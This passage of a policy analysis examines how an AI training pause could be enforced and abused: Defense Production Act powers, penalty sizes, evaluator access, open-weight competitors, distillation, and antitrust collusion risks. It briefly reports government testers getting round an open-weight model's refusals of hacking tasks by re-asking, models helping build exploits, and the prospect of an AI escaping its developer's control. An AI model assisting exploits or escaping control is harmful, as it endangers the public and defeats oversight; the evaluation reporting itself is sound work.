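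The one prominent attempt to use Title I against a frontier developer aimed to loosen safety limits. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic refused to let its model Claude be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein writes that the government could have demanded the existing model without the contract's restrictions, or ordered Anthropic to retrain the model without its built-in limits. He thinks the second demand would be much harder to defend, because it looks like an order for a new product, and companies may by default refuse orders for things they do not supply.

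Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, called both possibilities "without precedent", according to Grantham-Philips in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*. The administration had apparently dropped the threat by that Friday. Lawfare reported that Hegseth instead declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic* (2026) reported that Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools.

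Because the government never issued the order, no court ruled on it. A threat with an uncertain legal basis may still change a company's behaviour, which is somewhat encouraging for advocates of a pause. But a President could use the same power to break a pause. If he ordered A to train a model for the military during the six months, A would have a legal reason to resume, and section 707 of the Act would probably protect it from a claim by B.

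The penalty is also very small. The U.S. Code's *§ 4513. Penalties* punishes only wilful violations, with a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A general sentencing law might allow a fine of up to twice B's gain, but prosecutors would have to prove the gain. An injunction would matter more, and the regulations on the Act allow the government to seek one (Code of Federal Regulations, *Violations, penalties, and remedies*, 2009).

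Title I, unlike section 708, is also temporary. Its latest extension runs to 11 December 2026 (ASA, *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*), and the power to compel would end if Congress let Title I lapse during a pause.

### How large a penalty would have to be

Let *G* be B's gain from the secret run, *F* the penalty, and *p* the chance that B pays it. A company that cares only about money keeps the agreement if *p* × *F* is greater than *G*.

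Suppose again that *G* is $2 billion. If monitors would find the run half the time, and the authority would punish B in half of those cases, *p* is 25%. The penalty would then have to exceed $8 billion.

An authority could lower that figure by making B delete the model. The FTC did something similar in 2021, when it required the photo company Everalbum to delete facial-recognition models it had built from its users' pictures. If deletion eliminated the whole gain, B would lose *F* + *G* whenever the authority acted, and the penalty would only have to exceed $6 billion. In practice deletion would eliminate only part of the gain, because B's engineers would remember what they had learned.

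The next table compares these figures with maximum fines under existing laws, using an assumed worldwide turnover of $40 billion a year for B. The last two columns give the chance of punishment, *p*, above which cheating is no longer profitable.

| Maximum fine | Amount for B | *p* needed if B keeps the model | *p* needed if B must delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title I, basic fine | $10,000 | No chance is high enough | Almost 100% |
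| California's AI law, one violation | $1 million | No chance is high enough | Almost 100% |
| Shipping Act, wilful violation for a year | About $27 million | No chance is high enough | 99% |
| EU AI Act, makers of general-purpose models, 3% of turnover | $1.2 billion | No chance is high enough | 63% |
| EU competition law, 10% of turnover | $4 billion | 50% | 33% |

The EU AI Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could impose them only for a breach of the Act, not for a broken private promise. Even if legislators set the same fine for breaking a pause, B would gain more than it paid whenever it could keep the model, so better detection alone could not deter it.

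These results depend heavily on *G*, which is the hardest number to estimate. If B believed that a few months' lead would let its models improve themselves and leave every rival behind, it might value the run at more than the whole company is worth today. No fine could match that, because an authority cannot collect more than B has. The only reliable remedy would then be to prevent the run, for example by cutting off the computing power. Prison terms for executives might also help, since shareholders cannot serve them in the executives' place.

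### What enforcers would have to see

All the remedies so far depend on someone discovering the breach. Holland & Knight lists three things Amodei suggested developers might limit, each harder to check than the last.

**Computing power** leaves the most evidence, including chip purchases, electricity use and cloud bills. Suppose the agreement caps training runs at 10²⁶ operations, the arithmetic steps that chips perform during training. A signatory using 50,000 chips that each perform 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would reach the cap in 4 million seconds, or about 46 days. An inspector who checked the logs every month would see the run before it reached the cap, but one who checked every quarter might not see it until it was over.

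**Training runs** need closer inspection because the same chips also run existing models for customers. B could describe a forbidden run as customer traffic, split it into smaller runs that each stay below the cap, or claim that it was only adjusting an old model. The agreement would have to define a run precisely enough to settle such disputes, or a judge might find that B had not breached it.

Outsiders may be unable to see how a developer uses its AI systems internally. If the developers also agreed to limit how much research AI systems do themselves, a monitor would have to see what those systems were working on and judge how much of the work they had done.

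The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed could supply much of this evidence. They would come from organisations such as METR, which tests the abilities of frontier models, and would report incidents in real time. Reports alone would not punish anyone, so a pause agreement would need further terms:

1. The evaluator may tell the other signatories and the authority about a breach, despite any confidentiality agreement.
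2. The developer keeps its computing logs, so that a court can check the evaluator's account.
3. The developer cannot dismiss the evaluator, or withhold its fee, without the authority's consent.
4. Refusing access counts as a breach.

The fourth term matters most. Without it, B could shut the evaluators out in March and leave A with a suspicion but no proof. Bank supervisors do not have this problem, because they work for the government and the law gives them access. Evaluators invited in by the developer are in a much weaker position.

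Employees could also report a breach, since a large secret run would involve many engineers. Offering the first to come forward a share of the penalty, as American securities law does, might raise the chance of detection more cheaply than hiring another team of inspectors. Sparing the first company that confesses, the usual way to break up cartels, would help less, because B has no partner in the breach that might confess first.

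### Whether the government would punish a firm it needs

*p* depends on both detection and the government's willingness to act. The government may be reluctant to act if it relies on the company that has cheated.

The Anthropic dispute offers mixed evidence. The government broke with a major supplier, but it was punishing the company for being too cautious. Hegseth also let the military keep using Anthropic's services for six more months, which suggests that it could not easily do without them. Grantham-Philips notes the tension between calling a company a supply-chain risk and threatening to commandeer its product as necessary for national defence. If B's secret run produced the best available tool for defending military networks, officials might prefer using the model to deleting it.

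Boeing, one of the Pentagon's largest suppliers, avoided prosecution over two fatal airliner crashes in 2021 by promising, among other things, to improve its compliance programme. The Justice Department concluded in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement. After a judge rejected a plea deal, the department dropped the prosecution in 2025 in return for Boeing's commitment to pay or invest more than $1.1 billion. Boeing's importance to the military may not have been why the department dropped the case, but a developer that broke a pause could reasonably hope for similar terms.

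A pause would be more credible if enforcement did not depend on one official. A court can act on A's request even if the White House would rather do nothing, and so can a state attorney general with a law to enforce. The wallpaper cartel of 1898 used a simpler method, in which each member paid into a common pool in proportion to its capacity and forfeited its money if it broke the agreement. The selling company could audit members' books, and the contract treated refusing an audit as a breach.

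Developers with an exemption could do the same, with an independent trustee holding the deposits and paying them out when the evaluator certified a breach. B could sue to recover its deposit, and a court might still find that the forfeiture was a penalty, but B would have to start the lawsuit and go without the money in the meantime. For the deposit alone to deter B, it would have to be several billion dollars on the figures above, which is a lot to ask of a company that is free not to sign.

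| Instrument | B's duty | How a breach comes to light | What B faces | How B can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private pause contract, no exemption | None that a court is likely to enforce | A's own checks | A resumes training | At any time |
| Section 708 agreement alone | Follow the terms to keep the defence | Records and supervised meetings | Loss of the defence | Written notice |
| CATS Act notice with a contract | The contract's terms | Checks the companies arrange | Damages or a court order | As the contract allows |
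| Filed agreement, Shipping Act model | Follow the filed terms | Reports and subpoenas | Daily fines | Notice |
| Consent decree | Obey the court order | A monitor, if the decree provides one | Contempt of court | With the judge's permission |
| Public promise | Be truthful about it | Staff, investors, FTC inquiries | An FTC order, then fines for breaking it | A public announcement |
| Published safety plan in California | Follow the plan | Incident reports and staff | Up to $1 million per violation | Publish a revised plan |
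| Title I order | Obey the order | Government inquiries | Injunction, small fine, up to a year in prison | Win in court, or wait for the order or Title I to end |
| Pause statute | Stop when the law requires | Inspectors | Whatever Congress sets, including deletion | Only as the law allows |

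## Developers outside the agreement

Even large penalties would apply only to the companies that sign. Some American developers might refuse, and Meta is an obvious candidate, since Mark Zuckerberg did not endorse Amodei's September proposal. The organisers might also overlook smaller or newer companies. The Frontier Model Forum has no start-up members, according to Just Security, and SpaceXAI is not a member. Foreign companies would have no duty to join, and American approval would not protect them from competition law at home.

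Users of open-weight models would be even harder to reach. Anyone can download the weights, run the models on their own computers, remove the safeguards and share copies, and the developer cannot recall them. Chinese companies such as Z.ai, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek publish many of the strongest open-weight models.

### How far behind the outsiders are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May, Epoch AI published an estimate that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

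The gap in hacking ability may be wider. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the model matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from almost seven months earlier on the network attacks. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber gap at six to seven months in October, when GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. AISI and Epoch use different tests, so their figures do not show that the gap has widened again.

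Other evidence suggests that the gap is longer than four months. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although the companies hosting Chinese models for private tests may make them perform worse. These comparisons also cannot include models that closed developers have not released.

### A six-month pause with a four-month lag

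Suppose the American developers stop all training on 1 January and resume on 1 July, while the followers, who are four months behind, continue at their usual speed. The followers reach the Americans' January level on 1 May and are two months ahead by 1 July.

A complete halt can therefore last no longer than the lag if the leaders want to stay ahead. They could slow down for longer, since six months at half speed would cut their lead by three months and leave them one month ahead.

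Epoch's scores suggest that followers might catch up more slowly than this. The average gap was eight points. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in late January and its successor, K2.6, scored 151.6 in April, a gain of about 1.2 points a month. At that rate, closing that gap would take about six and a half months, so the Americans would still be slightly ahead on 1 July. This estimate is based on two releases by one company, and each score has a margin of error of several points.

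The two estimates can differ because the lag measures how long ago a closed model first matched the open one, and the leading closed models may have improved a lot since. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from another index. GLM-5.2 scored 51, which a closed model had reached 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had since reached 60.

### Whether the followers depend on copying

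These calculations assume that the followers would make the same progress without the leaders. Some may not, because they train their own models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. Anthropic caught Chinese laboratories using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, according to *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum testified that American models once led by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped cut the lead to four to six months. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy director, has said that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3.

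These accounts come from American companies and officials who want action against Chinese copying, and they leave unclear how much of the followers' progress depends on it. This dependence matters because copying can bring a follower up to the level of the model it copies but not much further.

The next table shows where the followers would be after a six-month pause, relative to where the leaders stopped. If the leaders keep selling their best models, the followers can copy them until they catch up, and then have only their own research. If the leaders block copying from the first day, the followers have only their own research throughout.

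| Followers' progress | Four-month lag | Seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| None of it depends on copying | 2 months ahead | 1 month behind |
| Half depends on copying, which continues | 1 month ahead | 1 month behind |
| Half depends on copying, which the leaders block | 1 month behind | 4 months behind |
| All depends on copying, which continues | Level | 1 month behind |
| All depends on copying, which the leaders block | 4 months behind | 7 months behind |

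So if followers do depend heavily on copying, stopping it could protect the leaders' position as much as shortening the pause would. But stopping it would be difficult because, as Just Security points out, access to any one comparable American model could be enough for a Chinese laboratory. A single American developer that stayed outside the agreement and kept selling such a model could give followers that access.

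### Conditions inside the agreement

The agreement could give signatories some protection through a participation clause, which would delay the pause until enough developers had signed. A company could then sign early without the risk of pausing alone. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, had such a clause. It could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's estimated consumption of those chemicals.

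For AI, the difficulty is choosing which developers must sign. Felstead reports that Anthropic wants a pause to include well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier in several countries. In late May, the best score on Epoch's index was GPT-5.5 Pro's 159.4. Requiring every developer within five points of that score to sign would have included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, and a margin of eight points would have added Moonshot. The wider margin would leave fewer developers near the frontier outside the agreement, but it would also let Moonshot, a Chinese company, prevent the pause by refusing to sign.

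The same kind of threshold could determine when a newcomer should join. A start-up far from the frontier would have no reason to accept inspections, but members could invite it to sign once its models came within the margin. They could not force it to sign, so they would have to offer something in return, such as early warnings or use of a shared testing laboratory.

A release clause would free the signatories if an outsider caught up. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 had such a clause, which let Britain, the United States and Japan exceed their limits on warships if construction by another country threatened their security. The treaty that succeeded it in 1936 had one too. Japan refused to sign the 1936 treaty, and in 1938 it would not tell the signatories whether it was building larger battleships. The signatories then raised their battleship limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons.

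An AI version would face the same secrecy problem, since an evaluator can test an outsider's published models but not its unreleased ones. It would also be open to abuse, because a signatory that wanted to resume training would benefit from a test that overstated its rivals' capabilities. Deciding when the clause should apply would be difficult too. If it applied once an outsider came within one month of the leaders, and the outsider started four months behind, the pause would end after three months. Waiting until the outsider caught up would be riskier, because the leaders would then need months to train a new model.

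A compromise based on the naval clause would let signatories train models up to the outsider's level but no further. It would also make it harder for the Attorney General to argue under the CATS Act that the pause raised overall risk by letting China get ahead.

### Cutting outsiders off

The signatories might want to deny outsiders chips or computing power. Google, Amazon and Microsoft, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, rent out computing power. Each may generally refuse a customer on its own. If they agreed with one another, or with rival developers, to refuse the same customer, the refusal would be a group boycott under antitrust law.

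A good motive has been a weak defence for a group boycott. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs, and about 12,000 retailers had signed agreements to cooperate. The Supreme Court held the boycott unlawful and rejected the need to stop copying as an excuse. American developers that jointly cut off companies accused of distillation would make much the same argument.

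In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a trade association tested gas burners for safety and gave a seal of approval to those that passed. A manufacturer alleged that its competitors had influenced the tests and that gas companies refused to supply gas for burners without the seal. The Supreme Court allowed the case to go ahead. Cloud companies that refused to serve any developer without a certificate from the pause's own evaluator could face a similar claim. Since 1985 the Court has judged some joint refusals under the rule of reason, but companies that control something their rivals need to compete still face the greatest risk.

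The 2026 exemption texts do not settle whether companies that agree to a delay may boycott developers who don't join, because they ban boycotts only in the clause on sharing information. Senator Schiff's office nevertheless lists boycotts among the things that "stay illegal" under the CATS Act. Outsiders' lawyers could argue that the delay clause covers only limits on the companies' own work, since the companies must file their notice before "undertaking" the delay. The signatories could reply that the clause does not specify whose AI it covers, and that Congress could have banned boycotts there as it did in the information-sharing clause.

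This ban could apply even to efforts against copying. If Anthropic found a fraudulent account and warned OpenAI, the information clause would protect the warning, and OpenAI could close its matching account. But if the two companies agreed not to serve the account's owner, the agreement would look more like a boycott, which that clause does not permit. They might then have to rely on the delay clause, which protects limits on the "use" of AI, and notify the Justice Department first.

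The government can cut off access without these difficulties. In June it placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for 18 days. Developers may lawfully join in asking officials for controls on chips or models, because that counts as petitioning the government. But export controls would not stop an American company that had declined to sign the agreement.

### A law instead of an agreement

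A general law could bind that company, just as marketing orders bind farm handlers that never signed. It could also avoid the loophole in the tobacco escrow laws, which let outsiders carry on if they paid. Anthropic has proposed a general law, though not a pause. Politico reported on 16 October that Anthropic was circulating a draft bill in Congress, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes the bill's main terms.

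Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine each developer and its most advanced models. The developer could pay them, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent danger of a listed kind would have 72 hours to tell the department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. No other agency could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

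The judge could act only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) observes that no incident disclosed so far has done that much harm. The department would not have to wait for a disaster, but it would need evidence that one was near.

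The draft builds on Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which proposed covering developers that meet both of these conditions:

1. They develop models that take more than 10²⁵ operations to train.
2. Their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million, or their annual budget for AI research and development exceeds $1 billion.

These rules would not cover a start-up with $300 million in revenue and a $900 million research budget, even if it trained one of the world's most capable models.

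The first condition might exclude many of the followers as well. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and DeepSeek-V3.2 about 4.2 × 10²⁴. Both are below the threshold, which GPT-4 passed in 2023 with 2.1 × 10²⁵. Yet Kimi K2.5 scored about 22 points higher than GPT-4 with little more than a quarter of its computing power. Epoch gives no estimate for newer models such as GLM-5 and Kimi K2.6, which may have needed more. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense over time.

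A Chinese developer above both thresholds could still ignore an American judge's order, at least for training in China, and no order could recall weights it had already published. The White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models have a similar gap because they have not so far covered open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

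The draft would also stop models one at a time. If a judge suspended OpenAI's model, Google could keep training a similar one until the department brought a second case. An industry-wide pause would need a broader trigger. California can now penalise a developer that breaks its own published safety plan, which is one way to enforce a pause. The draft could weaken this, because it would override some state rules on disclosing risks.

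Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, the rival House bill that would let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a dangerous model. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a bill of their own, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

### Whether a partial pause is worse than none

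Anthropic itself has warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it "lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically", as Felstead reports. There is some evidence that the developers likely to catch up are less cautious. Safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests of open-weight models. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got round this by asking a few more times. Kimi K3 helped British and American government testers develop exploits without objection, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

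The opposing argument is that a pause by the leaders does not make a follower's next model any better, and may make it worse if the follower has nothing new to copy. If followers are four months behind and copy nothing, the best model in the world after a six-month pause would be two months beyond where the Americans had stopped, rather than six. If the danger comes from the most capable model in existence, whoever owns it, the partial pause has delayed that danger by four months. The warning is right only if who is ahead matters more than how far AI has advanced.

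Which of these matters more depends on the danger. An AI system could escape human control from an American laboratory as easily as from a Chinese one, and a partial pause would delay when anyone could build such a system. But in a military contest, the side that stopped would lose its advantage.

AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders against cyberattacks can use the best closed models before attackers have anything similar. A pause that also held back finished models could waste some of that time, because open models would keep improving while defenders waited. Outsiders can also do harm without reaching the frontier. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 for each of six releases. A better design would give trusted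 defenders access to finished models during the pause, much as Anthropic gave them early access to Mythos.

The length of the pause probably matters most. A 90-day pause would end before developers four months behind had caught up, so it is hard to see how it could be worse than no pause. After a year-long pause, those that did not depend on copying the leaders would be eight months ahead, and the warning that a pause could be worse than none would be much harder to dismiss.

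## Safety as cover for collusion and barriers to entry

Critics of the 2026 proposals mostly argue that the leading companies want less competition and are using safety to justify asking for it. A pause that some developers refuse to join may also do little for safety.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, expressed this suspicion when he said that regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging". According to The Indian Express, he added that the companies were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He described this as his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

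Ferguson objects to combining regulation that makes a market expensive to enter with an exemption that lets the companies already in it agree to hold back. With the regulation alone, those companies still have to compete with one another, and with the exemption alone, newcomers can still undercut them. Companies that obtain both face much less competition from each other and from newcomers.

David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" in a reply on 13 September. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprints his post. Sacks argued that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier and can slow down whenever they like. He said they already have selfish reasons to do so, since they could face huge product-liability claims after a serious cyberattack and customers prefer predictable models.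 He told them to stop pretending they needed antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel".

Sacks suggested that the two companies could avoid superintelligence if they would simply "agree not to build it". Following this advice could get them into legal trouble, because section 1 of the Sherman Act covers that kind of agreement between rivals, and an adviser's encouragement would not protect them.

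Critics on the left share much of this suspicion. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, thinks existing law is enough. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". They do not oppose safety talks and propose a way to structure them until "real leadership arrives in Washington". Max von Thun, the institute's Europe director, warns against a "safety cartel" in the Tom's Hardware article *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. He points instead to the EU's AI Act, under which legislators decide what developers must test and report.

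### What the companies might gain

Open-weight models put pressure on the leaders' prices because they are cheaper to use and not far behind. Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that asking for pacing just then was "very suspicious timing".

The leaders also need investors. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his essay. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) puts Anthropic's losses from 2021 to 2025 at $10–15 billion and expects OpenAI to lose about $14 billion in 2026, while Meta made more than $60 billion in profit in 2025. A company losing money would welcome a chance to spend less on training if its rivals did too.

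None of this shows the safety warnings are false. Both von Thun and Loke believe the companies' fears are genuine, and companies can profit from warnings that are true. Critics such as Aidan Gomez, whose company Cohere competes with the leading AI companies, also have commercial interests.

A pause would protect Anthropic and OpenAI from open-weight competition only if something else, such as export controls or a licensing rule, held their rivals back. If the two companies stopped training while Chinese developers carried on, the Chinese models would catch up sooner. OpenAI reportedly supports a bill in Congress to restrict China's access to advanced chips, so a pause combined with such limits is plausible. Officials could test the companies' motives by asking whether they would still accept a pause without new limits on their competitors.

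### Five ways to abuse a pause

A pause could raise prices by limiting the supply of new models and by making an illegal price agreement easier to keep. Developers usually have trouble comparing prices because their products change every few months. If the products stopped changing, each company could more easily see whether a rival had undercut it. Even if prices didn't rise, subscribers might be harmed, because they would pay the same fee for a model that would otherwise have improved or become cheaper.

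Competing companies spend more on research than they would if they could all agree to spend less. Under the guidelines withdrawn in 2024, the agencies ordinarily left a research venture alone if at least three independent efforts had a similar ability and incentive to compete with it. Sovinsky explains in *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?* that the agencies' main concern was whether a venture's members could slow research. A pause is meant to slow research, and if every frontier developer joined, no independent efforts would remain.

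Developers that compare training schedules for safety reasons also learn when their rivals will launch products. Some also compete in other markets, such as cloud computing and web browsers. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said in September that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and did not need a waiver to talk, according to The Indian Express. No law requires a government official to attend such talks.

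Project Glasswing shows how safety cooperation can affect other markets. Anthropic gave more than 40 companies exclusive access to its Mythos model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. Madhavi Singh, writing in ProMarket, observes that Google could make its browser safer before smaller rivals could do the same, and that the security firm CrowdStrike was a member while smaller security firms were not. Anthropic had a serious reason to limit access, because attackers could have used the model too, but the exclusion could still harm competition.

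Townhall argues that large companies can afford audits and start-ups cannot. According to The American Conservative, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, or $200 million a year. That would be 1% of revenue for a developer earning $20 billion a year, but two-thirds for one earning $300 million. A small developer would need less checking, though some of the work, such as building tests for dangerous abilities, costs about the same no matter how few customers a model has.

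However, a start-up of that size would probably fall below the thresholds in Anthropic's proposed framework. It would face the barrier later, when it outgrew them and suddenly had to pay for evaluations. Legislators could lower the barrier by phasing in the duties or having the government pay for part of the testing.

A pause could preserve the current leaders' advantage. Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations from January. A developer that finished a larger run in December could keep selling that model, while a challenger that signed the agreement could not train one to match it. Townhall compares this to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and approved no new trunk carriers (major long-distance airlines) in 40 years. A cap that let everyone train up to the level of the best existing model would be fairer to challengers, but it would increase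 the number of dangerous models.

Developers could also use the safety tests to preserve the current competitive ranking. *The "Safety" Cartel*, a post on the blog AI Central, points out that a company helping to set a safety threshold has some influence over when a rival's model passes it. Developers that had already solved one kind of safety problem would benefit from a test that focused on it.

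### What studies of research ventures found

Economists have tested whether lawful cooperation on research leads companies to collude on their products. Two studies use data on American ventures that notified the government under the NCRPA or its 1984 predecessor. Both test for collusion indirectly, because companies that fix prices try to hide it.

*Collusion through Joint R&D* (Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts, 2010) uses market shares to test whether research joint ventures help their members collude. Members gain share from outsiders if they use a venture to cut their costs and sell more, but lose share if they use it to limit output and raise prices, because outsiders then fill part of the gap.

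In a simple example, five of six identical firms form a venture. Each firm has costs of $16 a unit, customers buy 100 units minus one for every dollar of the price, and each firm chooses the output that earns it the most profit.

| | Price | Members' share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| Before the venture | $28 | 83% |
| Members cut their costs to $9 and still compete | $23 | 91% |
| Members keep their old costs and act as one firm | $44 | 50% |

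In the real data, joining a venture made no significant difference to market share on average. But companies gained share when they joined ventures with firms that did not compete with them, and lost share when they joined ventures with direct competitors. The danger is estimated to begin when a company's ventures link it to 18% or more of its direct competitors, for example two out of eleven.

A pause agreement among the leading developers would be well above that level. But the market-share test could not distinguish an honest pause from a cartel, because the members of either would lose share to outsiders. If every developer signed, there would be no outsiders to compare them with.

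Sovinsky instead used a 1993 change in how the government treated cartels. The Justice Department made its leniency programme much more generous, so that the first company to confess to a cartel could escape prosecution more easily. This made collusion riskier, since members now had more reason to confess, but it did not affect the scientific value of joint research. If companies joined ventures only for the research, the change should not have discouraged them from joining.

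Among ventures formed between 1986 and 2001, the change reduced the average probability that a company would join by 41% for makers of computers and chips, 34% for telecoms firms and 33% for oil refiners. A chip maker with a 10% chance of joining a particular venture before the change would have had about a 6% chance afterwards. The size of the effect is uncertain, since the estimates for computer and chip makers range from 21% to 90%.

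Fines for cartels also rose sharply in the same years, among other changes. Higher fines would also discourage collusion, so they do not undermine the general conclusion. The law's extension to joint production, also in 1993, should have made ventures more attractive and hidden some of the decline.

Sovinsky describes a price-fixing case that seems to fit her results, though her study does not show that any particular venture fixed prices. Samsung, Hynix, Infineon and Elpida pleaded guilty to fixing the price of memory chips and paid more than $732 million in fines. Micron also took part but avoided criminal fines by seeking leniency. The companies had worked together in research ventures, including SEMATECH, a consortium of chip makers, but Sovinsky does not claim that they fixed prices at its meetings.

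The studies suggest that cooperation between direct competitors often serves as a cover for something else, even when the law forbids them to discuss prices. But the studies examine older industries and ordinary research, and provide little evidence about companies that cooperate because they fear their own products.

### Cartels that were legal

Until the late 1950s, price agreements between companies were legal and common in much of British industry. A 1956 law led most industries to abandon them. The economist George Symeonidis compared industries that had been cartelised with industries that had not. He found that collusion had slowed labour productivity growth, but found no clear sign that ending it changed the rate of innovation. This is mildly reassuring about collusion's effect on research. However, those cartels mostly controlled prices and left members free to innovate, while a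 pause would restrict innovation itself.

Finland also allowed cartels for decades. In *Anatomy of Cartel Contracts*, Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen (2019) studied the contracts of 109 legal cartels in Finnish manufacturing. Only about a third of the types of clause they found dealt with raising profits. The rest dealt with keeping the cartel together, for example by monitoring members or handling outside threats. An honest pause agreement would need many of the same clauses, so an official could not identify a cartel by its inspections and penalties. The official would have to look at what the agreement controls, and whether it covers prices, customers or existing products.

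The American codes of 1933 had the President's approval and probably raised prices all the same.

### The companies' replies

Developers can answer that a pause costs the leaders most, since they give up the lead that makes them valuable. Whether this is true depends on who else stops and on how much the next models would bring in from new customers. Suppose each of four leaders would spend $3 billion on its next model and gain $2 billion in sales to new customers, while the customers the four took from one another would cancel out. If all four stop, each comes out $1 billion ahead, even if it does not believe in the danger. If each would have gained $5 billion from new customers, the pause costs it $2 billion.

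Outsiders cannot check these figures, but an approving authority could demand the companies' accounts and forecasts. It would also have to consider developers outside the pause. If those developers keep training, they catch up and the leaders lose their advantage, whereas an agreement that binds everyone lets the leaders keep their positions and give up little. A wider pause is therefore usually better for safety and also more attractive to a cartel.

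Developers might also argue that officials can monitor the terms, which is partly true. Officials can check computing logs to see whether a company is training, and most developers publish the prices of their models. But the alleged side agreement between MSC and ZIM suggests how much a regulator can miss even while it is receiving reports. It is also hard to judge whether a price is too high, because officials don't know what it would have been without the agreement. Signatories that raised their prices would lose customers to open-weight models, so developers outside the agreement reduce the risk to consumers even though they make a pause less effective.

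The third reply is that **refusing an exemption leaves the race as it is**. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, argues that competitive pressure "can lead to underinvestment in safety". In August, Ferguson himself described competition among model developers as "pretty ferocious", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He meant it as praise, but the companies say this competition is why it is so hard for any of them to slow down alone.

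The reply leaves out the alternatives to an exemption. Congress could require every developer to pause after a failed test, with no agreement among them. Sacks and Townhall prefer to rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm they cause and does not burden start-ups in advance. Liability gives developers a reason to avoid an attack that would cost them a few billion dollars, but it works badly for a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth. Refusing an exemption therefore makes most sense to someone who expects Congress to act or thinks the worst dangers are remote.

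### Which safeguards each instrument has

An exemption can include safeguards against most of these abuses. The table compares four instruments that earlier sections described in detail.

| Safeguard | Section 708 | CATS Act | Shipping Act model | Business review letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official presence | At every meeting | None | Reports to the regulator instead | None |
| Public terms | Finding published, agreement sent to Congress | Secret notice | Agreement filed, notice published | Request and reply published |
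| Expiry | Five years, renewable | None | None required | None |
| Bar on price and customer talks | Protects only what the agreement covers | Only in the information clause | None; lines may set rates together | Only if the plan has one |
| Independent trigger | Only if the sponsor writes one | None | None | Only if the plan has one |
| Terms for entrants | Sponsor chooses whom to invite | No duty to admit | Rate-setting groups must admit lines on equal terms | Newcomers need their own letter |
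| Review afterwards | Officials monitor; the defence can fail in court | Companies must prove their purpose; the Attorney General can sue | Mainly the regulator; no antitrust damages | Private and state suits with triple damages |

Section 708 has the most safeguards, but it does not specify who decides when a pause starts. The CATS Act has the fewest safeguards and relies almost entirely on review after the fact, and customers cannot easily sue over an agreement they have not heard of.

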